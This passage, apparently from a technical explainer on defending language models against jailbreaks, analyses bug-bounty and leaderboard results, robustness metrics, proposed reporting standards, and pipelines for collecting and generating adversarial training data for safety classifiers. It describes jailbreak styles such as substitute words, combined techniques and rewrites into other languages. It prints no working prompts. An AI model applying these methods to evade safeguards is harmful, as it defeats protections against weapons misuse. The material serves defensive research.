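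The intervals probably understate the true uncertainty, because one person may discover a method and submit several variations on it, which makes the discoveries less independent. Queries also vary in how much effort they take. The production system received about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour, so participants probably sent many of them with scripts. More automated queries that fail would lower the rate per query without making the system any safer.

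Discovery times are also hard to compare. Four jailbreaks against the older pair answered all eight questions at half detail, and their discoverers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find them. One jailbreak did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. Serious vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find.

The production system's single serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that no other system had such a high minimum discovery time. But the minimum tends to fall as the number of discoveries rises, so the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be much quicker than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

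Nobody in the bounty got the production system to answer all eight questions at half detail, but the cascade's record shows why this isn't conclusive. In 569,000 bounty queries, no jailbreak got the cascade to answer all its target questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert red teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty's result depended on who had taken part.

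### When no attack succeeds

The 3/n limit for false positive rates also applies to failed attacks. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate p is the rate at which that would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failed attempts, the success rate could still be 0.3%.

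For FAR.AI's tests in July 2026, Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in over 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red teamer had chosen.

Running every combination on every question would have been too expensive, so the researchers used three stages. They first tried each combination on eight questions per domain, and it had to succeed on at least four. It then had to succeed on half of 24 new questions. They tried the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 questions, with a required success rate of 75%. The table counts the combinations that succeeded in at least one domain.

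| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The difference between the two pairs of models is far too large to be due to chance. By the rule of three, the zeros are still consistent with up to 0.3% of all the combinations working against Claude or GPT. With over 100 million combinations, that could mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's collection.

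The expert's failure on every attempt against Claude and GPT is more reassuring than another 500 failed random attempts would be, because the expert did 12 to 26 times better than chance on other models. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's choices worked, compared with 6.3% of random combinations. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The rule of three doesn't apply to the expert's choices, though, because they aren't a random sample.

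The grader's miss rate on strongly defended models is also unknown, because none of the 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the human check was a real jailbreak.

All 1,500 attacks were also static. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. So we learn least from the leaderboard about the two models that did best on it. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview about the leaderboard on The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

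### Success rates, hours and dollars

Testers report robustness in several units, and each depends on more than the safeguard.

| Measure | Example | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons | Which attacks the tester tries |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.005 for Anthropic's production system | How much participants automate |
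| Hours to a working jailbreak | Over 7 hours for one model | The attackers' skill and tools |
| Cost of finding a jailbreak | $58 for Grok 4.5 | The price of queries and how the tester counts similar attacks |

The 1.4% comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses attacks from the company's public red-teaming competitions and measures the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, scored 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra or 12 against Gemini. In practice, some attacks work repeatedly and others never do, so the number of attempts would vary a lot, and a single success is much less than a universal jailbreak.

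The number of hours an attack takes is easier to understand, but it depends heavily on who is attacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested safeguards with several leading developers. In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about 10 minutes with a public attack the team already knew, but needed over 7 hours to break the newer one. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". His team has two years of experience and a growing set of tools, so it should break models faster than most people would.

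Jailbreaking times are most informative when the same team tests several targets. The institute needed about 5 hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to developers' targeted investment in safeguards such as separate classifiers. More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. In a competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in scores on a science benchmark accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

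Estimates of the cost of a jailbreak can change a great deal with the method. The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok at $24 and describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain. The accompanying paper also gives a more elaborate estimate, which accounts for near-duplicate attacks and the expense of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. That estimate is $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The order of the models is the same under both methods.

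The $14,200 bound for Claude and GPT needs even more care. It is a lower bound on the average cost of a successful attack, because the calculation starts from the rule of three, but the paper presents it as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent a tenth of that would still succeed about one time in ten.

The paper also reports the same $14,200 bound for both models and every domain, whether or not attackers first test candidates cheaply. These figures should differ, because the formula includes the price of a query and the number of tests per candidate. The bound is best treated as a rough common limit, and it covers only attackers who search at random through FAR.AI's collection.

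### Disagreements over "no universal jailbreak found"

Developers often report that red teamers found no universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a simple model based on their most successful participant. In the model, someone building a weapon has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

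The weak point of this argument is that it assumes the steps are independent. An attacker who fails at one step can spend more time on it, use someone else's method or look the answer up elsewhere. The researchers offer the model only as an illustration, and their results show how much sharing could help, since different participants together answered every question at half detail.

Whether a jailbreak counts as universal also depends on the definition. In Anthropic's first bounty, it had to get answers to all ten questions. FAR.AI requires 75%, so eight out of ten would be enough. Nine reports in the bounty got answers to at least seven questions at half detail. Any that reached eight would have been universal by FAR.AI's standard, although the two organisations grade answers differently.

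Researchers also disagree about how much progress these results represent. Davies said his team had broken every model it had tested, and he expected attackers to develop more complex methods as defences improved. He said of resisting dedicated attackers, "We're a long way from cracking it". Gleave had also been fairly pessimistic about defences until recently, according to his interviewer. Timm and colleagues now describe the strongest models' safeguards as imperfect but much more robust than earlier ones.

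These positions conflict less than they seem to. Davies was describing skilled people who adapt their attacks, and the models they attacked are now at least a year old. FAR.AI tested newer models with attacks that don't adapt. A model could resist all 1,500 of those attacks, and the institute's team could still break it in a day. The remaining disagreement is about how much protection a day's delay provides. It would probably stop someone who tries a few published methods and gives up, and it gives the operator time to notice repeated flags on the account. It would do little against a well-funded group that needs to succeed only once, especially if the group can then pass the method on.

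A claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak is therefore hard to evaluate unless the developer also reports who attacked the system, for how long, what feedback they got, and how many harmless requests the system refused during the test. Refusals of harmless requests are easy to overlook. FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, counts only successful attacks, so a model that refused every chemistry question would get a perfect score for chemistry.

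### Proposals for a common standard

FAR.AI calls its collection of attacks a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must resist known and easily discovered jailbreaks that other developers already defend against. A model's failure shows that an attacker could succeed with methods that take little effort. Passing is much less informative, and the launch announcement describes the result as "not a certificate of safety".

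Some proposals aim to make safety test results easier to compare. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* proposes testing the same system with and without attacks and grading both by the same criteria. The difference shows how much safety the attacks remove, but it would be small for a system that was already unsafe without them. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. This removes the incentive to refuse everything, but the index tests refusals only under common attack techniques.

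*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Frontier Model Forum proposal to rate the severity of each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The proposal resembles CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate software flaws. Such a rating could distinguish an awkward method that gets answers to six of eight questions from an easy one that gets answers to all eight. Anthropic's count of serious vulnerabilities treats the two alike.

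The broadest proposal, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, comes from the research organisation GovAI and makes seven recommendations. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, along with false positive rates on harmless prompts. They would also report in a standard way how easily attackers can get past the safeguards, and how well the model performs once they have. Reporting the model's performance after a successful attack would cover the loss of accuracy that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

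GovAI also wants a separate report for each major way of using a model, because a company may apply different safeguards to different customers or platforms. Requirements would become stricter as models become more useful for biological work, and developers would have to explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings. Vetted researchers could get access with fewer restrictions and more oversight.

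The recommendations would make results easier to compare, but they don't specify how much robustness is enough. GovAI outlines "safeguard levels" that would combine several kinds of evidence and indicate which attackers a system can withstand. It acknowledges that current evaluations focus mostly on the model's own safeguards and leave out parts of the wider system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Each level would also have to specify the attackers' skill and budget, since Anthropic's cascade withstood the participants in its bounty but not experts outside the bounty.

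## Collecting adversarial data from people

Developers can hire red teamers to look for harmful requests that get past a classifier, add the ones they find to its training data, and repeat. Researchers call these examples adversarial data because people write them to defeat the current classifier.

### The collection cycle

A round of collection has six steps:

1. Train the classifier on all the data collected so far.
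2. Have people write harmful requests that try to get past it.
3. Have other people label each request under the written policy, without seeing the writer's label.
4. Write a hard negative for each confirmed miss, for instance by replacing the detail that makes the request harmful.
5. Keep part of the new data out of training as a fresh test set, and add the rest to the training data.
6. Retrain, and make the new classifier the target of the next round.

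The third step matters more here than in ordinary data collection, because selecting for misses also selects for labelling mistakes. Suppose people submit 1,000 requests, 50 of which are harmless under the policy. If the classifier passes all 50 and misses 10% of the other 950, then 145 requests get through, and about a third of these apparent misses are correct decisions. Training on the 50 harmless requests as harmful would teach the classifier to raise false alarms.

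The fresh test set is also biased against the old classifier, because it consists of requests that classifier missed. Suppose two classifiers each miss a random 20% of attacks. If people collect the first one's misses, the second will catch about 80% of them, even though it is no better. Testers have to attack both classifiers to compare them.

### Why a miss teaches more than another random example

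The toy classifier described earlier flags totals above 0. It missed a weapons request framed as a scene for a novel, which got a total of −2, or a score of 0.12. The slope of the training penalty for this request is 0.12 − 1 = −0.88. For an ordinary harmful prompt from the training set, with a total of 1.5, the slope is −0.18, so the missed request changes the weights almost five times as much. If all the classifier's numbers are ten times larger, the missed request has as much influence as about three million ordinary harmful prompts.

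This influence also has to affect the weight of the right feature. Suppose the toy classifier detects two more features, fictional framing and a request for working details of a weapon, both starting with a weight of zero. The missed request has both features. A matching hard negative might ask for a scene in which a character builds a weapon, without working details. Each of the two training steps in the table adds the label minus the score to the offset and to the weight of every feature present.

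| | Before | Miss only | Miss and hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of fictional framing | 0 | 1.23 | 0.78 |
| Weight of working details | 0 | 1.23 | 1.28 |
| Offset | −2 | −0.77 | −1.22 |
| Total for the missed request | −2 | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| Total for the harmless scene | −2 | 0.45 | −0.44 |
| Total for a harmless how-to question | −0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

Trained on the miss alone, the classifier also flags the harmless scene, because nothing in the example shows which of the two features matters. Adding the hard negative to the training data fixes this. But the offset has risen in both versions, so both now flag the harmless how-to question, which the classifier used to get right. Training on the old examples along with the new ones would lower the offset again.

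### The first experiments, on offensive messages

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, ran this kind of cycle at Facebook AI Research. They trained a classifier to detect offensive messages, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers each tried to write five offensive messages that the classifier would not flag, with two attempts at each message. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

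The researchers collected 1,000 messages that beat the classifier in each of three rounds. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 to 2.56 and then 1.6. For comparison, crowdworkers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without trying to beat a classifier. The table gives F1 on the offensive class.

| Test set | Wikipedia data only | Plus 3,000 ordinary messages | Plus 3,000 adversarial messages |
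|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier's score of 0 follows from the design, since every adversarial message had to get past it. Likewise, the classifier that the workers had just beaten scored 0 on the third round's test messages, while an older one with less training data scored 32.1. Comparing 41.8 with 67.6 is fairer and shows a large benefit from adversarial data.

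Adversarial training also made the classifier raise many more false alarms on Wikipedia comments. Its precision fell from 85% to 71%, while its recall rose from 82% to 86%. The lack of hard negatives may be part of the reason. All the harmless messages that Dinan and colleagues added came from an existing collection of small talk, so the classifier could partly rely on differences between small talk and the workers' writing.

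The adversarial messages were less direct than the ordinary ones. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with 1% to 3% of the adversarial ones. In samples of 100, the share containing figurative language rose from 11% to 19%, and the share that required world knowledge to understand rose from 8% to 14%.

The researchers then had workers add an offensive reply to an existing conversation and try to get it past the best single-message classifier. The workers' average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, because a reply that is harmless alone can be offensive in context. A classifier trained on 3,000 of these replies reached an F1 of 66.4 when it read the conversation and 59.0 when it read only the reply.

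*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to conversations with a chatbot. The team published the work again in 2021 as *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*. Workers chatted with a bot for 14 turns and tried to get it to say something offensive. Three other people checked each label. The workers produced 5,784 conversations, in which about 40% of the messages were offensive.

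A classifier trained on both this data and the older datasets scored an F1 of 80.8 on held-out conversations from the same collection, while the best classifier not trained on this data scored 61.5. A version that saw only single messages scored 78.3, so most of the gain didn't depend on seeing the rest of the conversation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the test closely resembles the new training data. On the three older test sets, the new classifier scored one or two points lower than a classifier of the same size trained without the new data.

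### Hard negatives and repeated rounds

Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, added hard negatives to the cycle. They started with a hate speech classifier trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets, and had 20 trained annotators attack it over four rounds. In the first round, they wrote only original entries. In the other three, half the data consisted of copies edited as little as possible to change the correct label, for instance by redirecting an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. The final dataset had 41,255 entries.

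The share of new entries that the current classifier got wrong fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The annotators were also getting better at attacking, so the classifier may have improved between the last two rounds even though its error rate barely changed.

Results on HateCheck, the set of 29 functional tests described earlier, are consistent with the toy example. After training on the first round, which had no edited copies and was nearly two-thirds hateful, the classifier was right on 91% of HateCheck's hateful entries but only 67% of its harmless ones, fewer than before that training. By the end, it was right on 95% of the hateful entries and 93% of the harmless ones. The edited copies probably helped with the harmless entries, although the later rounds also added other data.

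The overall rise on HateCheck from 60% to 95% probably overstates how much generalisation improved. In the second round, Vidgen and colleagues gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck tests many of the same ones. Copying can't explain the result, because they found only 21 near-exact matches among HateCheck's 3,728 entries.

They also found that a classifier can learn the habits of the people who write its training data. Performance dropped substantially on entries from annotators whose work they had left out of training. From then on, about half of each test set came from such annotators. A small team of experts writing weapons questions would probably cause the same problem, so testers should hold out writers as well as datasets.

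### How much longer attackers needed

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured the effect by how much time attackers needed. Their classifier at Redwood Research filtered the output of a story-writing model and had to block any sentence that introduced an injury. They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

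The researchers attacked the classifier in three ways, retraining it after each. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand, then a language model paraphrased these into 12,514 more, and then contractors produced 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers removed an ordinary example for each adversarial one they added, which kept the training set the same size. Adversarial examples made up about 11% of it.

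To measure progress, the researchers assigned each contractor a random classifier each day without telling them which one. This avoids the bias in the fresh test sets because people attack every version. The table shows the average time to find a miss in a smaller experiment on the first and last versions.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
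| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The time roughly doubled in both cases. An ordinary test would not have shown this difference, because each version missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a random sample of about 100,000 passages. The false positive rate stayed at about 25%. That rate was acceptable because the story-writing model could produce another sentence, but an operator who can block only 0.1% of harmless users' requests couldn't set the threshold so strictly.

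A contractor with the tool could still find a miss every 26 minutes. The misses that contractors found later tended to be borderline, such as an injury that the text only implies. But when the researchers used the tool, they found more direct injuries that the final classifier missed, partly because they searched differently. The earlier classifiers also missed most of the examples these contractors found against the final one, so those examples mainly reflected old weaknesses that three rounds of training hadn't removed.

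### Whether the benefit extends to other data

In all these experiments, the clearest gains were on attacks like the ones in training. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether adversarial data also helps on other kinds of input. The task was to answer questions by highlighting words in a short passage. The researchers randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool one model (BERT), questions meant to fool another (ELECTRA), or ordinary questions. Everyone worked from the same passages for the same base pay, so the groups are unusually comparable.

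Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on adversarial tests from earlier research, by 6 to 9 points in one comparison. They did worse on most of 12 other test sets, and BERT did significantly better on nine of those when trained on ordinary questions. The figures below are averages of the paper's exact-match scores over all 12 test sets. The adversarial questions come from the group trying to fool BERT, and each added set has about 11,300 questions.

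| Added questions | BERT, added only | BERT, with original data | RoBERTa, added only | RoBERTa, with original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | – | 46.6 |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 23.4 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 42.2 |
| Random sample of adversarial attempts | 30.2 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary | 33.2 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 47.7 |

Keeping only the questions that fooled a model hurt performance much more than asking people to write adversarial questions did. RoBERTa, the strongest model, did worse with these questions added to the original data than with the original data alone. A random sample of the same workers' questions, whether or not they fooled a model, worked nearly as well as ordinary data once the researchers mixed in the original examples. Labelling errors may account for some of the difference, since other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and a model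 that answers correctly can appear to have been fooled if the label is wrong.

Trying to fool a model also changed what people wrote about. Workers in the group attacking BERT wrote fewer questions about dates and people, apparently because BERT answered those well. Data collected this way contains too few examples of what the attacked model already handled well, so a safety classifier trained on it could become worse at detecting plain harmful requests.

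Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, replied that one round is too few. In their task, a model decides whether a sentence follows from a passage. To make many rounds affordable, they used only ten passages. Workers wrote 550 sentences a day for 20 rounds. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model the researchers retrained after every round.

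The researchers tested the trained models on about 1,000 sentences that experts had written without trying to fool a model. Ordinary data worked best for the first four rounds, but adding more of it then helped little. By round 20, the model trained on sentences written to fool a constantly updated target was right 84.4% of the time and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. The model trained on sentences written to fool an unchanging target scored between the two. Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each, but the researchers considered them better value in the long run.

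The updated target also led to more varied data. The workers used 25,600 distinct word pairs, compared with 23,300 in the ordinary data, and their sentences had fewer shortcuts to the label. A model given the sentence without the passage predicted the label correctly 75% of the time in the ordinary data and 70% in the adversarial data.

The two studies can be reconciled, because Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against fixed models, and Wallace and colleagues also found ordinary data better after one round. People can keep using the same few weaknesses in a fixed model, but they have to find new ones when it is regularly retrained. Mixing in ordinary data also reduced the harm in the first study, and the classifier in the injury experiment performed no worse on ordinary text when about 89% of its training data was ordinary.

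However, the second study doesn't show that many rounds help on unfamiliar material. Its expert test used the same ten passages as training. On two outside test sets, all three groups' models did about as well as the model they started from. Many rounds can cover a known area thoroughly, but a classifier attacked only with chemistry questions may not get better at catching requests about cyberattacks.

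Poor results on ordinary data also matter differently for a safety classifier than for a question-answering system. Few people ask a question-answering system questions designed to confuse it, so better performance on those questions matters little if ordinary answers get worse. People do attack safety classifiers, so an operator might accept slightly worse results elsewhere in return for catching more attacks, but can't accept a large rise in false alarms on ordinary traffic. In each round, operators therefore need to test the classifier on ordinary traffic and a category of attack left out of training, as well as on new attacks.

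### Experts or crowdworkers

Crowdworkers can write thousands of examples quickly. Xu and colleagues found that workers who went on to do more conversations had been better than average at provoking the bot from their first one, so letting workers return tends to improve the pool. Workers often began with obvious profanity, which existing classifiers already caught. When new instructions suggested open questions on sensitive topics instead, workers got more offensive replies from the bot while writing fewer offensive messages themselves.

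But experts are still needed for requests for hazardous knowledge, at least to label them. Even on simple topics, labelling gets harder as the attacks improve. In the injury experiment, two labellers disagreed on 0.4% of ordinary test passages and 10.2% of adversarial ones. In the hate speech project, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth.

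Recent human-written datasets for language models, such as FORTRESS and BioSecBench-Refusal, rely much more on specialists. Few crowdworkers could have written the biology tasks that hide a hazard in a data file. Both sets are small and intended for testing, so a developer who trains on them needs a new test set.

The classifiers in the six older experiments had at most 622 million parameters, and none of them detected requests for sensitive information. People took minutes to find each miss. Serious vulnerabilities were rare in Anthropic's later bounties, although individual misses were certainly more common. People now find new attack methods too slowly for a developer to expect tens of thousands of varied examples from them. It makes more sense to have people discover methods and language models produce variations on them.

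### Pay and feedback

The simplest scheme is to pay people for each example that fools the model, but this rewards them for repeating whatever works. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.75 for five questions plus $0.15 for each that fooled the model, so a worker could double the base pay. Vidgen and colleagues paid a flat £16 an hour, but annotators still reused sentence templates and changed only the group they mentioned, partly to raise their success rate. The researchers banned templates after the second round.

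A bonus also needs to wait until the label has been checked, or people can earn it with harmless requests that the classifier was right to pass. Wallace and colleagues paid only after other workers had confirmed the label. A developer could also reserve the full bonus for new methods and pay little or nothing for rewordings. Otherwise, someone who takes an hour to find a method and three minutes to reword it would earn 20 times as much per hour by rewording. Judging what is new takes time and can cause disputes, so hourly pay with a bonus for new methods may be the best compromise.

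Assigning subjects also adds variety. Dinan and colleagues suggested a random topic half the time, and each annotator in the last round of the hate speech project had an assigned group to focus on. For sensitive information, a developer could assign each writer a policy category and a class of attack, and limit how many examples each writer contributes.

Detailed feedback makes attackers faster. In the injury experiment, highlighting and word suggestions cut the time per miss by 35% to 41%. Wallace and colleagues found that their adversarial data also gave the best results when they trained a different, newer model on it, which suggests that such misses don't only exploit quirks of one classifier. Writers should also spend long enough with one target to learn its weaknesses, since workers in the chatbot study succeeded more often later in a conversation. When testing, feedback should match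 what a real attacker would see, or the test will underestimate how long an attacker needs to find a miss.

Collection and testing can also use different thresholds. Ziegler and colleagues accepted training examples that scored below 0.05, but the final filter blocked anything above about 0.002, so it would have blocked many of those examples. The looser threshold gave them more examples for the same effort. In the final test, contractors' passages had to score below the stricter one.

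### Annotators' welfare and hazardous text

Writing and reading abuse for weeks can be distressing. More than half the annotators in the hate speech project had been targets of online abuse. Vidgen and colleagues followed published guidance on monitoring annotators' well-being, gave everyone training and individual meetings, held a daily team meeting, and let people work flexible hours. They also kept the team small so that they could look after everyone, which made the writing less varied.

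With weapons or cyberattacks, the main danger is the information itself. Developers can train a prompt classifier on questions alone, so writers may need to see only its score, not the guarded model's answer. An exchange classifier also needs answers. A developer can limit the danger by choosing target questions whose answers aren't hazardous, as Anthropic did in its first bounty, although a classifier trained only on these might miss hazardous content. If real hazardous answers are needed, a few vetted experts can handle them on restricted systems. For private data, writers can invent the people and their details.

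Successful attacks also need protection from misuse after they are collected. The hate speech and injury projects published their datasets, which let other researchers check and reuse the work. Vidgen and colleagues considered the risk of misuse small because their data revealed no new kinds of weakness. That reasoning doesn't apply to a new jailbreak that still works on a deployed product. A developer could instead publish how many attacks of each class succeeded, and share the prompts only with vetted testers until the retrained classifier blocks them.

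## Generating adversarial data with models, retraining and keeping up

Once someone has found an attack method, a language model can turn it into thousands of training examples within hours. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the Chinese security company Sangfor that writes about 4,000 examples of a new threat in roughly five hours. Not all of these are misses; on the two threats with published figures, the deployed classifier was wrong or unsure about 52% and 42% of the examples. In the injury experiment, contractors with the editing tool needed 26 minutes per miss, so 4,000 misses would have taken over 1,700 hours. The pipeline is much faster, though the comparison is rough because the injury classifier had already been through three rounds of attacks.

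Developers can also plan which kinds of examples a model will generate. For instance, 20 policy categories, 10 languages and 8 styles of request make 1,600 combinations, and a model can write 20 examples of each. The weakness of this method is that it produces no examples of styles that nobody thought to list.

### The Constitutional Classifiers pipeline

Anthropic's January 2025 system is the best-documented example for weapons questions. Sharma and colleagues start from their two lists of categories, one harmful and one harmless. In the chemical weapons version, the harmless list covers ordinary chemistry (such as water purification), harmful requests unrelated to chemistry (such as phishing), and everyday requests (such as workout plans). Phishing counts as harmless here because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content.

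A model without safety training then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Even this model sometimes refuses, so another model filters out the refusals. Otherwise the classifier would learn from refusals labelled as harmful answers.

The transformations come next. They change an example's form but are meant to keep its meaning, so that the example can keep its label. They include translation, paraphrase, different system prompts and known jailbreak styles, used separately and in combination.

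For automated red teaming, the researchers give a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and ask it to invent new attacks for the generated questions. For long or multi-turn attacks, the model writes a template that further calls fill in. They also add pools of harmless material, which they collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations.

The prompt classifier is a language model fine-tuned to complete a sentence with its verdict. It also learns to flag attempts to set up a code with the guarded model, whatever the topic. The response classifier has to give a score at every token, and its training penalty is

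L = λ · L_text + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ).

Here y is the label of the whole answer, pₖ is the predicted probability, after k tokens, that the whole answer is harmful, and BCE is the cross-entropy penalty given earlier. L_text, weighted by λ, is the ordinary next-token prediction penalty. It discourages the model from drifting too far from normal language modelling.

At the start of training, pₖ is the score at token k. It gradually changes and, by three-quarters of the way through training, is the highest score up to that token. Suppose the first four tokens of a harmful answer score 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The fourth token receives a penalty of 1.2 under the first definition and about 0.1 under the second. The second definition matches how the classifier works in use, where one high score ends the answer. But it corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so the researchers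 phase it in.

Both definitions penalise low scores on the opening tokens of a harmful answer, even if nothing harmful has appeared yet. For their later probes, Cunningham and colleagues used a penalty that concentrates on the most relevant tokens, so a probe can treat the opening as harmless until the rest of the answer appears.

Sharma and colleagues got the best results by starting from a model that had only been pretrained. Models with safety training did worse, probably because they had already learned a broader definition of harm than the policy's.

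### How well the classifiers generalised

To test the chemical-weapons classifiers, the researchers combined jailbreak components into thousands of attempts at ten questions. Of the attempts that worked on an unguarded model, 5,681 used components and transformations absent from the training data, and some of these were designed to beat classifiers. The guarded system blocked about 95% of held-out attempts, compared with 14% for a Claude model with only its refusal training.

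This is good evidence that the classifiers can recognise a familiar kind of question when it is disguised in a new way. It is much weaker evidence about how they handle unfamiliar questions, since every attempt was a version of the same ten questions. The researchers also chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms. This makes the classifiers look slightly better than they are, though the effect is probably small because there were only two thresholds to choose.

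Most of these tests scored complete answers, but real users see text as it is generated. In a separate check on 10,000 answers, the system blocked 96.7%, but 117 of those already contained harmful information by the point where the classifier would have cut them off, so it stopped about 95.5% before any harmful information appeared.

Larger classifiers caught more attacks at the same false positive rate in every comparison across five model sizes. Increasing the size of prompt classifiers also narrowed the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. More training data helped substantially. More kinds of transformation generally helped too, even with the amount of data fixed at a quarter of the usual total, so variety itself must have been useful.

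Response classifiers did better on the "unseen" attacks than on the familiar ones. The new attacks transformed the prompts, which a response classifier never receives, so its input wasn't necessarily unfamiliar. They also tended to degrade the guarded model's answers, which may have made those answers look more suspicious. A proper test would hold out some kinds of answer from training, such as answers that use substitute words.

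The substitute-word attacks that helped push Anthropic towards an exchange classifier worked because the earlier classifiers lacked context, so more generated data would probably not have stopped them. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing prompt classifier could serve as an exchange classifier without any special training once it could also read the response.

The harmless list helped the classifiers catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from it. Including them improved robustness by over 40%, even though both versions had the contractors' harmless pool. A classifier that scores ordinary chemistry too high needs a higher threshold to stay within its false-alarm limit, and more attacks then fall below that threshold. Removing any one of the three harmless groups also hurt performance.

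False alarms remained common on specialist questions. The classifiers caused about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. They added 3.4 points to the refusal rate on users' chemistry questions and flagged 26% of a set of graduate-level chemistry questions. Larger classifiers flagged fewer of the graduate-level questions at the same robustness, so the false alarms seem to be partly due to the classifiers' limited capability in chemistry.

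### Where new kinds of attack come from

A pipeline that transforms questions in known ways needs new ways to transform them, and *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took these from real users. The researchers collected 16,854 prompts from public chat logs in which people had tried to get harmful content, and used GPT-4 to name the tactics in each. Grouping similar tactics left 5,688 distinct ones. A language model then combined several at a time to disguise plain requests, and two filters removed attempts that went off topic or became less harmful. The public dataset has 262,000 prompts with responses, including harmless prompts disguised in the same ways. Much the same group built WildGuard and used this method to produce some of its training prompts.

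Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) put more effort into selection. A model wrote 100,000 examples from combinations of topic, use, type of harm and place. Another model criticised batches of these and suggested how to make them more varied or harder, which produced 20,000 more. After adding 14,000 examples from an existing dataset, the researchers grouped similar texts and kept 15,000, mostly those a language model was least certain about. Three people labelled each one, so a prompt that was meant to be harmful did not automatically get that label.

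The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma beat WildGuard on ShieldGemma's own prompt test (an F1 of 82.8 against 77.9), but that test came from the same pipeline as the model's training data. It scored slightly lower than WildGuard on ToxicChat, an outside test (69.4 against 70.8). The generated data was all in English, and Ming and colleagues found that the same model scored only 40 on harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese.

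### Attackers that learn from the classifier

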